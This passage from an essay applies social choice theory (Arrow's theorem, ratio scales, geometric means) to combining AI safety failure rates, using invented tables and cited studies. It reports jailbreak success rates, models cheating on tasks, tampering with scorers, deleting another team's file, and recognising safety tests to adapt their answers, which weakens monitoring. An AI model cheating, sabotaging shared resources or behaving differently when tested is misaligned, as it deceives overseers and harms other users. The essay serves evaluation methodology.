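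The proof needs one more adjustment if ratings must be whole numbers. If we treat B's and C's deception scores in the invented table, 2 and 5, as ratings, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 5 turns them into 1 and 10. The reverse map turns 1 and 10 back into 2 and 5, but it would turn a third model's rating of 6 into 3⅔, which no judge can award. The adjustment is to give every other model the same rating as one of the two being compared, so that the map applies only to those two numbers. Ten ratings are also enough to put any three models in any order, and the proof of Arrow's theorem never involves more than three at a time.

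Even the assumption of equal steps is often too strong. Morreau and Weymark mention surveys in which people describe their health as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor, and researchers code the answers from 5 down to 1. The words convey only an order, so the codes 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would work equally well. Sen's theorem shows that even equal steps on each criterion would not have justified adding up the engineering scores in the example from Jacobs and colleagues.

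Rating from 1 to 1,000, or averaging the ratings of fifty judges, places models more precisely on each criterion but does not make ratings comparable across criteria. Instructions to the judge can make them comparable if they specify that a given rating, such as 7, stands for equally serious conduct on every criterion. The evaluator can then rank models by their worst rating. Whoever writes the instructions decides how important each kind of failure is relative to the others.

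Latent-trait scores raise the same problem. A latent-trait model assumes that each AI model has an unobserved tendency, such as a tendency to deceive, and estimates it from which test items the AI model fails. Unlike a plain failure rate, the estimate accounts for some items being harder than others. But the data usually don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so the statistician sets both by convention, for example by putting zero at the average of the tested models and making the unit one standard deviation. If the evaluator fits a separate scale for each criterion, the average across criteria depends on these conventions. Using the same convention for every criterion doesn't show that one standard deviation of deception matters as much as one standard deviation of rule-breaking. Setting the zero and unit from the tested models also makes each model's score depend on which other models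 took the test.

### Whether criteria have to be comparable

For a long time, social choice theorists took these results to show that social choice must either rely on interpersonal comparisons or be dictatorial. Arrow had restated his theorem in 1951 as a result about what follows from excluding interpersonal comparisons of welfare. Sen showed that adding interval scales changes nothing but that adding comparisons changes a great deal. By the 1970s, as Baccelli recounts, several writers were repeating the conclusion. For safety scores, it would mean that an evaluator who cannot compare scores across criteria cannot rank the models acceptably.

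Most social choice theorists now reject this claim because some rules satisfy weak Pareto and non-dictatorship, handle every table and assume no comparability. These rules escape the theorem by giving up score independence. One counts how many other models each model beats on each criterion, and another rescales each criterion by the range of its scores. In a 2004 survey quoted by Baccelli, Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond consider abandoning independence perhaps the most promising escape and deny that comparability is indispensable. Blackorby and Bossert still conclude, in the same year, that reasonable principles require interpersonal comparisons, but they treat independence as fixed, so the two positions differ less than they seem to.

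Baccelli argues that a rule can keep score independence without assuming any comparability between criteria, provided the scores are positive and on ratio scales. This contradicts the newer view that one must give up either independence or non-comparability. It is possible because the ratio of two scores on one criterion has no units, so it can be compared with a ratio on another. What a rule can do therefore depends on whether it must satisfy independence, whether scores are comparable across criteria, and how much the scores mean within each criterion.

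Baccelli also defends a revised version of the old claim. He argues that a rule that ranks models acceptably must compare either the criteria's scores or something else about the criteria. An evaluator might give up score independence and use the other models' results to convert each criterion's scores into a standard form. The order of models A and B would then depend on their converted scores. But if the evaluator refuses to compare converted scores across criteria, the rule can use only the models' order on each criterion. The conversion has not changed that order, so the rule again satisfies Arrow's independence condition. The conversion therefore helps only because the evaluator treats the converted scores as comparable. Arrow seems to have seen this, since he wrote in 1967 that irrelevant alternatives might be useful precisely because they permit meaningful interpersonal comparisons.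 Baccelli only sketches the general argument, which covers most but not all known rules.

Fleurbaey and Hammond had already considered the weaker claim that social choice requires comparisons of something, and thought it not very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. They have a point, because the word "comparison" can hide the difference between counting how many models rank between A and B on deception and judging how bad deception is. Still, the revised claim is useful to someone reading a safety ranking. An evaluator may say that deception and rule-breaking are incomparable and publish an overall ranking anyway. Unless one criterion decides everything, that ranking rests on some exchange rate between the two. The rate might be one place in the order on deception for one place on rule-breaking, and a reader can ask why it is the right one.

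## What kind of number a failure rate is

Judges' ratings and latent-trait scores need a zero and a unit, and somebody has to choose them. A failure rate seems to need neither. If a model breaks a rule in 3 of 100 runs, its failure rate is 3 per cent, and nobody can stretch or shift that number without misreporting what happened. This suggests a quick way out of Arrow's theorem:

1. A failure rate is a proportion.
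2. Proportions are on an absolute scale.
3. Numbers on an absolute scale are comparable across criteria.
4. The impossibility requires an invariance condition that rules out such comparisons.
5. So Arrow's theorem does not apply to scoring rules that use failure rates.

An evaluator can write the same failure rate as 3 per cent, 0.03 or 30 per thousand. This does not undermine the second premise if the convention is the same for every criterion. For example, dividing every number in the invented table by 100 still leaves B with the lowest sum. Okasha addresses a similar issue with probabilities, which are on an absolute scale only given the convention that an event that is certain to happen has probability 1. If another positive number could be used in place of 1, they would be on a ratio scale.

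### Okasha's example from probability

Okasha also uses probabilities to give a working example of the escape. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, rank scientific theories by prior probability times likelihood. The prior probability is how plausible a theory was before the evidence came in, and the likelihood is how probable the theory makes that evidence.

If we treat the two numbers as criteria, this rule satisfies weak Pareto, because a theory that is higher on both has the higher product. It satisfies score independence, because the order of two theories depends only on their own priors and likelihoods. Neither number is a dictator, because a large enough advantage on one can outweigh a disadvantage on the other. The rule can meet all three conditions because it uses the sizes of the probabilities as well as their order.

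Okasha proves that limits on the numbers do not explain how the rule escapes Arrow's theorem. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the priors of rival theories can't add up to more than 1, so the rule doesn't have to work for every possible table of numbers, as Arrow required. Failure rates have limits too. Suppose that a rule used only the order of scores on each criterion and satisfied Arrow's other conditions for every table of numbers between 0 and 1. Some increasing functions squeeze the whole number line into that interval without changing any order, so one could squeeze any table this way and apply the rule to the result. That would give a rule for all tables, which Arrow's theorem shows is impossible. The limits alone therefore don't help a rule that uses only order.

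An evaluator who averages failure rates therefore avoids Arrow's theorem. But averaging lacks the justification that the Bayesian rule has. By the laws of probability, the theory with the larger product is more probable given the evidence, whereas no such law connects rates of deception and rule-breaking with how safe a model is. A's failure rates in the invented table add up to 15 per cent, so the expected number of failures in three runs, one for each criterion, is 0.15. The sum is meaningful, but it counts a lie and a broken rule as one failure each.

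### Larger numbers and worse failures

In the invented table, B deceives the user in 2 per cent of runs and C breaks a rule in 1 per cent. We can't tell from these rates alone which is worse. If 5 per cent of a hospital's patients waited more than an hour and 1 per cent received the wrong drug, we wouldn't conclude that the waiting was the bigger problem.

Okasha warns that "meaningful" is a technical term in this debate. A comparison between scores is meaningful if it stays true however the scores are permissibly re-expressed, even if there is no point in making it. He adds that it is "a comparison of real numbers, not of the quantities that they represent". Failure rates have this property, which may be called numerical comparability. Comparability of importance is a separate property, which requires that a failure of one kind matter more than a failure of another, or a specific number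 of times more.

Numerical comparability is enough to escape the theorem, which concerns only which numbers a rule may use, but it isn't enough to justify the rule. Suppose an evaluator wants to rank models by the harm they do, and calculates the harm on each criterion as the failure rate multiplied by a severity weight. If she has no idea what the weights are, she has no reason to prefer one positive multiplier over another for either rule-breaking or deception. She can then rely only on comparisons that stay the same when each column is multiplied by its own positive number. Her failure rates are still on an absolute scale, but her harm scores are on separate ratio scales. Some ways around the theorem remain, but averaging isn't one of them, because doubling the rule-breaking column moves first place from B to C.

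### Whether criteria need a shared scale

In *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen*, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga (2015) argued that richer information would rarely let scientists escape Arrow's theorem. He accepted that some virtues of a theory have absolute measures. The simplicity of a statistical model, for instance, can be measured by counting its adjustable parameters. But the theory that genes consist of DNA has no parameters to count, and a virtue such as fruitfulness may never allow more than a ranking. Stegenga held that two virtues can be compared only if they "share the same scale". If one has a numerical measure and the other only a ranking, the only non-arbitrary way he sees to put them on the same scale is to reduce the numbers to a ranking too.

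He illustrates the problem with two people choosing a holiday. Alexa's utility is 1 for France and 3 for Germany, while Beth's is 2 for France and 1 for Germany. Germany wins 4 to 3. But if Beth's numbers should be three times as large, France wins 7 to 6. Adding the utilities assumes that a unit for Alexa is worth the same as a unit for Beth.

In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) replied that a shared scale isn't necessary. If simplicity and fit with the data each have their own ratio scale, we can still say that a change of theory raises simplicity by a larger percentage than it lowers fit. He said that this much comparability is enough to avoid the impossibility if scores are non-negative. He also denied that comparability restricts what Alexa and Beth may do with their numbers, since an invariance condition restricts only the rule that combines the numbers.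 He saw little real disagreement about how often the impossibility can be avoided this way, since both sides think that it can in some cases and not in others.

Okasha is right about the shared scale, but I think he and Stegenga were partly answering different questions. Stegenga asks how much support simplicity gives a theory, and whether that can be compared with the support fruitfulness gives. Okasha calls this wording infelicitous and asks only how to measure simplicity itself. Simplicity can be measured by counting, but judging how much it supports a theory means judging how important it is. An absolute measure of every virtue would therefore answer Okasha's question but not Stegenga's.

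Stegenga complains that only some scientific virtues have absolute measures. Safety criteria avoid this problem when every column of the table is a failure rate, but not when an evaluator puts a failure rate for deception next to a judge's rating for tone.

Another of Stegenga's objections applies more easily to AI safety scores. Statisticians often measure a theory's fit by adding up the squares of its errors, and Stegenga points out that they could use fourth powers instead. Okasha answers that the choice of measure is separate from the scale it is on. That's correct, but an evaluator has to settle both. Two ways of measuring deception may both produce proportions, which are on an absolute scale, and still give very different results.

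### One attempt or ten

Evaluators often try to make a model fail, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards. They report the share of cases in which they succeed as an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing two such rates makes sense only if both estimate quantities worth comparing and do so accurately. In a medical trial, nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that safety researchers often make comparisons of this kind.

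The number of attempts is the simplest example. If a model fails with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it gets through all k of them without failing with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose an evaluator of the three invented models allows ten attempts to make a model break a rule, and counts a failure if any attempt succeeds. The evaluator still allows only one attempt for each of the other two criteria.

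| Invented failure rates (per cent) | Rule-breaking, one attempt | Rule-breaking, ten attempts | Sum of all three criteria, before | Sum of all three criteria, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 26.3 | 15 | 38.3 |
| Model B | 9 | 61.1 | 13 | 65.1 |
| Model C | 1 | 9.6 | 14 | 22.6 |

C now has the lowest sum, and B falls from first place to last. The models have not changed, and both versions of the rule-breaking column are proportions. For small rates, 1 − (1 − p)^k is close to k × p, so allowing ten attempts at one criterion has much the same effect as giving it ten times the weight. Allowing k attempts multiplies another measure of the same tendency, −ln(1 − p), by exactly k. Someone who regards the number of attempts as arbitrary can therefore rely on the ratios between the models' scores on that measure, but not on the size of the scores.

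Allowing ten attempts on every criterion doesn't restore the old ranking. The sums become about 98 for B, 105 for A and 106 for C, so A overtakes C. The order of the models within each column stays the same, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises whenever p does. A rule that uses only ranks has an advantage here, since it produces the same result for one attempt as for ten.

Researchers have compared rates based on very different numbers of attempts. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, a team reported that its new jailbreaking method succeeded for 89 per cent of harmful requests, against 31 per cent for an established rival. The new method drew 392 answers to each request and selected the most promising, while the rival was judged on one answer. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts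 will succeed. The gap between the methods might have been smaller, or absent, with equal numbers of attempts.

Simply repeating a prompt can rival a jailbreak. Junjie Chu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, complied with 31 per cent of 160 supposedly harmful prompts when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave it the same prompts 50 times each at a high temperature, which makes answers more random, and it complied at least once with 83 per cent of them. The best jailbreak in the earlier study reached 88 per cent. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 50 plain repetitions are clearly a strong baseline.

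No single number of attempts suits every purpose. A criminal who wants instructions for a weapon can keep asking, so the chance of a refusal on the first attempt is a poor measure of the danger. But a user whom a chatbot deceives usually hasn't tried repeatedly to make it do so. It might make sense to allow many attempts for harmful requests and one for deception, but the evaluator then has to defend those numbers, because they affect the ranking as weights do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, instead estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. This method avoids fixing the number of attempts, but its result is an amount of money, which can't simply be added to a failure rate.

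### When the prompts differ

The formula assumes that every prompt is equally likely to make the model fail. Real prompts differ in this, so even the order of two models on a single criterion can depend on the number of attempts.

Suppose the rule-breaking rates of A and B, 3 and 9 per cent, come from 100 prompts. A has a 3 per cent chance of breaking the rule on each attempt at any prompt, while B always breaks it on nine of the prompts and never on the other 91. With one attempt per prompt, A does better. If each prompt gets ten attempts and counts as a failure when any of them breaks the rule, A's expected rate rises to 26.3 per cent while B's stays at 9, so B does better.

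These are the two extremes. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards, so for a given average, a spread of probabilities across prompts can only lower the failure rate after k attempts, though never below the rate for one attempt. A 9 per cent rate for one attempt is therefore compatible with any rate from 9 to 61.1 per cent for ten. To find the actual rate, an evaluator has to repeat each prompt and record the results separately.

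Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in Llama 2 models. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings. The average success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20 per cent for most settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once rose with the temperature. Randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost never succeeded a small chance, which added up over 49 attempts.

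The simple formula could be misleading, as in the case of a public contest run by Gray Swan. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of success, anyone who made 1,200 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Yet only 1,179 participants, or 26 per cent, ever did. Either the successes were concentrated among certain people, models or methods, or many participants made only a few attempts. Both percentages are correct, but the first is a proportion of attempts and the second is a proportion of people.

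### Which prompts and which runs

A failure rate also depends on what the evaluator asks. Some of Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps or how adult websites charge subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues see no reason for a model to refuse such prompts. They judged that answering one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, but that seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A model that answers all ten gets a failure rate of 100 per cent on them, which mostly measures its willingness to answer questions about politics.

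Small changes in wording can matter as much. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the instructions. Without a warning, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0 per cent, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. With the sternest warning, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate was 8.5 per cent. But four models cheated more after a warning, so the effect of wording cannot be treated as a multiplier common to all models. An evaluator has to decide which instructions resemble those that real users will give.

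In the same study, the cheating rate depends heavily on which runs go into the denominator. When given no warning, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Passes obtained by cheating made up 15.4 per cent of all runs and 37.1 per cent of all passes. A reader who saw 15.4 per cent for one model and 37.1 per cent for another might think the second far less honest, although the figures could describe identical behaviour.

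A failure rate also depends on chance. Kouremetis's 1,518 runs covered 22 models, 23 tasks and three sets of instructions, with one run for each combination, so a single run moves a model's rate under one set of instructions by more than four percentage points. Even with 100 runs, one observed failure is compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. More runs would narrow that range but wouldn't correct a bad choice of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likewise distinguishes gaps in evidence that more data can close from those it can't.

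### The judge's mistakes

A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each run counts as a failure, and it makes mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an attack has succeeded, and that people in different cultures may judge the same content differently.

Suppose that the judge correctly flags a share t of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless runs. If the true failure rate is p, the expected recorded rate r is

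r = t × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (t − f) × p.

At the low failure rates that safety evaluators hope for, false alarms can outnumber real failures. If 1 per cent of runs are failures, and the judge catches all of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless runs, the recorded rate is about 6 per cent, and five in six of the recorded failures are false.

A judge that misses some deception can change which model wins, even if it misses the same share for every model. If it misses half of all deception in the invented table and makes no other mistakes, the deception rates for A, B and C fall from 11, 2 and 5 per cent to 5.5, 1 and 2.5. The sums become 9.5 for A, 12 for B and 11.5 for C. A moves from last place to first and B from first to last, the same result as halving the weight on deception.

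This is a problem for the argument from absolute scales, because the recorded rates are on an absolute scale but the evaluator cares about the true ones. As long as the judge flags real failures more often than harmless runs, t − f is positive, and the recorded rate is a positive linear map of the true rate. If the evaluator uses a different judge for each criterion and knows only this about them, they know the true rates only up to a separate positive linear map on each criterion. Sen showed that the impossibility still holds in this case, called the interval case. Evaluators can usually learn more by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions, which lets them estimate t and f and recover the true rate as (r − f) / (t − f).

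The same correction for judge error won't work for every model if the judge's error rates vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right in 80 per cent of cases on each. The expected recorded failure rates can still differ, at 60 and 46 per cent. For example, the judge might catch 90 per cent of the first system's failures and wrongly flag 30 per cent of its harmless answers, but catch 76 per cent of the second system's failures and wrongly flag 16 per cent of its harmless answers. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model.

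In their example from published results, researchers tested a jailbreak on two older models, Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge that applied fixed rules recorded success rates of 24 per cent for Haiku and 40 per cent for Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent. The order reversed, so even the result of a rule that used only the models' ranks would have depended on the choice of judge.

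### Models that recognise tests

The difficulties so far would arise even if models behaved the same way in tests as they do elsewhere, but models may behave differently. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that notices a test may give the answers that evaluators expect.

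Testers may be able to spot when a model recognises a test by reading the text in which it plans its actions, but such checks may be becoming less reliable. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in the systems it tests before release. If a model can recognise a test without anyone noticing, a low failure rate is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

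If a model recognises a share q of tests and never fails those, its recorded failure rate is (1 − q) × d, where d is its failure rate in the remaining tests. If model C in the invented table recognised nine in ten of the rule-breaking tests, its recorded rate of 1 per cent would correspond to a rate of 10 per cent when it does not suspect a test. That would raise C's sum from 14 to 23 and put it last. The rates for A and B would need the same correction only if they recognised tests as often as C, and there's no reason to expect that they do.

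Unlike a judge's mistakes, this error is hard to correct by checking a sample of the runs, because the transcripts show only what the model did in the test. Evaluators can make the tests more realistic or look for failures outside tests, as OpenAI does by monitoring its models during internal use. But a failure rate from that monitoring would be a share of the tasks OpenAI's staff happened to set, which again may not resemble the tasks a buyer has in mind.

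### Rates that already contain weights

A failure rate is often already the output of a scoring rule, although the argument from absolute scales treats it as an input to one. The cheating rate that Gray Swan publishes in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, is the mean of a model's rates in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and include tampering with the program that scores the task, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

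The mean gives each of the 25 scenarios equal weight. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, whether it had deleted a colleague's file or only inflated its own score. The 11 environments don't all have equal weight, because 25 scenarios can't be divided evenly among them. Gray Swan could have weighted by environment or by the harm done instead, and either result would still have been a proportion.

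This is an ordinary way to build a benchmark, and any broad criterion needs something like it. "Complying with a harmful request" covers requests for nerve gas and requests for pirated films, and a single percentage depends on how many of each the evaluator includes. Treating every scenario as a separate criterion would make these weights explicit, but the evaluator would have to choose 25 of them.

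## Ratio comparisons and the geometric mean

Adding failure rates is a problem for an evaluator who can't say how much worse one kind of failure is than another, because doubling one column of the invented table changes which model comes first. Multiplying the rates avoids this. The products are 33 for A (1 × 11 × 3), 36 for B and 40 for C, so A comes first. If the evaluator doubles every rule-breaking rate, the products become 66, 72 and 80, in the same order. Multiplying a column by any positive number multiplies all three products by that number, so the evaluator can rank the models without knowing the severity weights. The cube roots of the products, about 3.21, 3.30 and 3.42 per cent, are the geometric means of the failure rates and give the same ranking.

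Like the Bayesian product of prior probability and likelihood, this rule satisfies weak Pareto and score independence and has no dictator. It ranks the models in every table of positive failure rates, so it escapes Arrow's theorem in the way Baccelli describes for positive scores on separate ratio scales. He calls this result under-appreciated and notes that Fleurbaey and Hammond's 2004 survey omits it.

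### Why ratios are enough

A ratio scale has a true zero, meaning none of the thing measured, so an evaluator may multiply a column by a positive constant but not add a constant to it. The impossibility proof for interval scales needs both operations.

If we divide each column of the invented table by B's score, B scores 1 on everything, while A scores 0.5 on harmful requests, 5.5 on deception and about 0.33 on rule-breaking. These ratios don't depend on the units, so an evaluator can say that A's deception rate is 450 per cent higher than B's while its rule-breaking rate is only 67 per cent lower.

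A rule could combine the ratios in many ways, but few of them give a transitive ranking. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that a continuous rule for positive scores that satisfies weak Pareto must be a weighted product. Such a rule raises each score to a fixed power, called its exponent, and multiplies the results. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. The reason is easiest to see if we call a change in a model's failure rates acceptable when it doesn't lower the model's overall place:

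1. If the rule looks only at the scores and ignores their units, whether a change is acceptable depends only on the factors by which it multiplies the rates.
2. By transitivity, two acceptable changes made one after the other are acceptable together. Their factors multiply, so the logarithms of the factors add.
3. Half of an acceptable change, measured in logarithms, is acceptable too. If it lowered the model's place, making it twice would lower the place further.
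4. For any change, either it or its reverse is acceptable. Together with continuity, this means that the acceptable changes are all those on one side of a flat surface through the point of no change.
5. The equation of that surface sets a weighted sum of logarithms to zero, which is the same as setting a weighted product to one. Weak Pareto rules out negative weights.

Failure rates can't exceed 100 per cent, but this doesn't affect the argument, because multiplying any two lists of positive scores by small enough numbers brings them below that limit without changing their ratios.

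The first step is open to dispute, because a rule needn't ignore units. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, gives the example of incomes in different currencies. A rule that accounts for currency can convert yen to dollars before applying a formula. Similarly, an evaluator willing to state a unit of harm for each criterion can go back to adding scores, so the product is for evaluators who can't or won't state one.

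### A precedent in computer benchmarks

Engineers who compare computers often time several programs on each machine and divide each time by that of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace argued in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986) that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them. The invented table shows how this can happen. Each row below divides the failure rates by those of a different reference model and takes the arithmetic mean.

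| Reference model (invented data) | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 1.73 | 2.93 |
| Model B | 2.11 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| Model C | 1.78 | 3.22 | 1.00 |

Lower is better, so each model comes first when it is the reference. With geometric means, A comes first in every row, because changing the reference only multiplies each column by a constant. A safety evaluator would have the same problem if they divided each failure rate by a reference system's rate and then took the arithmetic mean across criteria.

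Critics of the geometric mean reply that it isn't proportional to the time a computer takes to run the programs, which is what its owner cares about. A similar objection applies to safety scores. In 100 runs on each criterion, we would expect B to fail 13 times in total and A 15 times, yet the product puts A first.

### What the exponents decide

With equal exponents, halving one failure rate counts as much as halving any other. For A, halving the deception rate would prevent 55 failures in 1,000 runs, while halving the rate of compliance with harmful requests would prevent 5. For small changes, a one-percentage-point reduction in A's harmful compliance rate therefore counts eleven times as much as the same reduction in its deception rate. For C, which has rates of 8 per cent for harmful compliance and 5 per cent for deception, it counts only five-eighths as much. This difference between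 models is hard to defend if a lie does the same harm whichever model tells it. The product avoids severity weights only by rewarding proportional improvements, which an evaluator who wants to minimise total harm has no reason to value.

The exponents can also differ. An exponent of 2 on deception means that halving deception counts as much as cutting another rate to a quarter.

| Exponents (invented data) | Model A | Model B | Model C | First place |
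|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 33 | 36 | 40 | A |
| 2 on harmful requests | 33 | 72 | 320 | A |
| 2 on deception | 363 | 72 | 200 | B |
| 2 on rule-breaking | 99 | 324 | 40 | C |

The exponents matter as much here as weights do in a sum. Even with equal exponents, each criterion's influence depends on how the evaluator divides up the criteria. Someone who measured deception in two ways and got the same rates from both would in effect give it an exponent of 2, which puts B first.

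Every criterion also needs a true zero. Suppose an evaluator has failure rates for deception and a judge's ratings for tone, and the ratings are on an interval scale. If a one-point better rating made up for a doubling of deception, half a point or a tenth of a point would too, because the size of a point is arbitrary. One point would then make up for two doublings, or ten, and so for any increase in deception, however large. The only alternative is that no tone rating makes up for any increase in deception, so a single criterion determines the ranking in either case.

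*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) discusses a more general theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya. It covers criteria that fall into groups, where scores may take any value but can't be compared between groups. If the rule is continuous and meets conditions much like those above, one group alone determines the ranking, and the others don't even break ties. Hedden and Nebel think the most promising response is to reject the way invariance conditions connect measurement scales to rankings. Sakamoto's currencies also cast doubt on that connection.

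### Counting failures or successes

The same test results can be reported as a failure rate, which has its natural zero when a model never fails, or as a success rate, which has its natural zero when a model always fails. If failures rise from 1 to 2 per cent, the failure rate doubles but the success rate falls by only about a hundredth, from 99 to 98 per cent. Any rule based on ratios therefore depends on which rate is used.

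In the invented table, the products of the success rates are 0.874 for B, 0.865 for C and 0.855 for A. A higher product is now better, so A falls from first place to last. Adding the rates instead of multiplying them would have avoided this, because the model with the lowest sum of failure rates always has the highest sum of success rates.

If each model gets one run per criterion and the runs are independent, the product of its success rates is the chance that it passes all three criteria, and the product of its failure rates is the chance that it fails all three, which is 33 in a million for A. A hospital would probably care more about the chance of passing all three. But an evaluator who multiplies because nobody knows the severity weights has to use failure rates. Harm is proportional to how often a model fails, so changing a severity weight is equivalent to multiplying a column of failure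 rates, not success rates, by a constant.

Using odds avoids the choice between counting failures and counting successes. The odds of failure are the failure rate divided by the success rate, so counting successes instead replaces each number with its reciprocal and leaves the ranking unchanged. The products of the odds put A first, then B, then C. However, this order now depends on the severity weights, because multiplying a failure rate by a constant doesn't multiply the odds by a constant.

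### Zeros and negative scores

If C had broken no rules in the invented table, its product would be zero and it would come first, even if it complied with 80 per cent of harmful requests and deceived the user half the time.

Okasha says that separate ratio scales avoid the impossibility as long as scores are non-negative, which allows zeros. This is right under weak Pareto. Strong Pareto also requires a model to rank above another if it does better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others. Weymark and Tsui proved that the impossibility returns under strong Pareto if scores can be zero and the rule is continuous.

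To see the conflict, suppose that models X and Y never break a rule, but X deceives the user in 50 per cent of runs and Y in 5 per cent. Strong Pareto ranks Y first. Now keep those deception rates, but suppose that both models break rules very rarely, X far more rarely than Y. If the ratio between their rule-breaking rates is large enough, a weighted product with positive exponents ranks X first. Let X's rate of rule-breaking shrink to zero, and then Y's. By continuity, X must still rank at least as high as Y, which contradicts strong Pareto. The plain product ranks the two models as tied because both score zero.

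Models that rarely fail often have no observed failures, but this is weak evidence about their true failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a p of about 3/n, so a model with no failures in 100 runs could have a true rate of up to 3 per cent. At that rate, C's product would be 120 and C would come last.

Evaluators can replace each zero with a small positive number, but the choice of number can decide the ranking. C would rank first with any replacement below 0.825 per cent and last with any above 0.9 per cent. The ranking can also be sensitive to small changes in low positive rates. If the invented rates came from 100 runs each, one more failure by A on harmful requests would double its product to 66 and move it from first place to last.

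Scores could be negative if an evaluator measured each model's improvement on its predecessor, with zero meaning no change. Weymark and Tsui proved that when scores can be negative, any continuous rule that satisfies weak Pareto and does not depend on the units of the scores must have a dictator. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a simpler proof.

With two criteria, deception and rule-breaking, the central step starts from the fact that changing the units can turn any gain into any other gain and any loss into any other loss. Only the signs therefore matter when we compare a model with one that hasn't changed. Suppose a gain on one criterion never made up for a loss on the other. By weak Pareto, a loss on one criterion alone would also be worse than no change. By continuity, a one-point loss on rule-breaking would be worse than some tiny loss on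 deception, which would be worse than some even tinier loss on rule-breaking. But changing the units of rule-breaking can turn the one-point loss into the tinier one without affecting the loss on deception, so the tinier loss on rule-breaking must be worse than the loss on deception. This is a contradiction, so on one of the criteria even the smallest gain must make up for any loss on the other. Nebel extends this from comparisons with no change to all comparisons.

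### Judges' errors in a product

Missed failures distort the ranking less when the evaluator multiplies failure rates than when the evaluator adds them. A judge that misses half of each model's deception halves every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas the same error changed the winner when the evaluator added the rates.

False alarms do more damage, because even a system with no real failures would have a recorded failure rate above zero. Suppose the judge catches every real failure on harmful requests but also flags 1 per cent of harmless runs. The recorded rates on that criterion become 1.99 per cent for A, 2.98 for B and 8.92 for C. The products become about 66, 54 and 45, which reverses the ranking. The sums rise to about 16, 14 and 15 and keep their order. An evaluator who multiplies failure rates therefore needs to estimate the judge's false alarm rate very accurately,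 especially where real failures are rare.

### The number of attempts

Changing the number of attempts can change a ranking by products, just as it can change a ranking by sums. If the evaluator allows ten attempts at rule-breaking and one at each of the other criteria, the products of the failure rates become about 289 for A, 244 for B and 382 for C, so B overtakes A. Multiplying a different quantity avoids this.

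Let p be the chance that a model fails on one attempt, P its chance of at least one failure in k independent attempts, and h = −ln(1 − p). Since 1 − P equals (1 − p)^k, the same quantity calculated from P is

−ln(1 − P) = −ln((1 − p)^k) = k × h.

Allowing k attempts therefore multiplies h by k, just as a change of unit would. Giving every model the same number of attempts on a given criterion multiplies all the products of h by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. With p and h both in per cent, the products for one attempt are about 35.7 for A, 38.5 for B and 43.0 for C. With ten attempts at rule-breaking, they are about 357, 385 and 430.

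This result requires a model's chance of failure to be the same on every attempt and for every prompt within a criterion. If prompts differ, the evaluator can calculate h for each prompt and average the results, and the average is still proportional to the number of attempts. But h is infinite for any prompt on which the model always fails. The rates must also be above zero, and the exponents must not change with the number of attempts.

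The product of the success rates is less robust. Allowing k attempts on every criterion raises each product to the power k, which doesn't change the order, but allowing ten attempts on one criterion and one on the others can change it.

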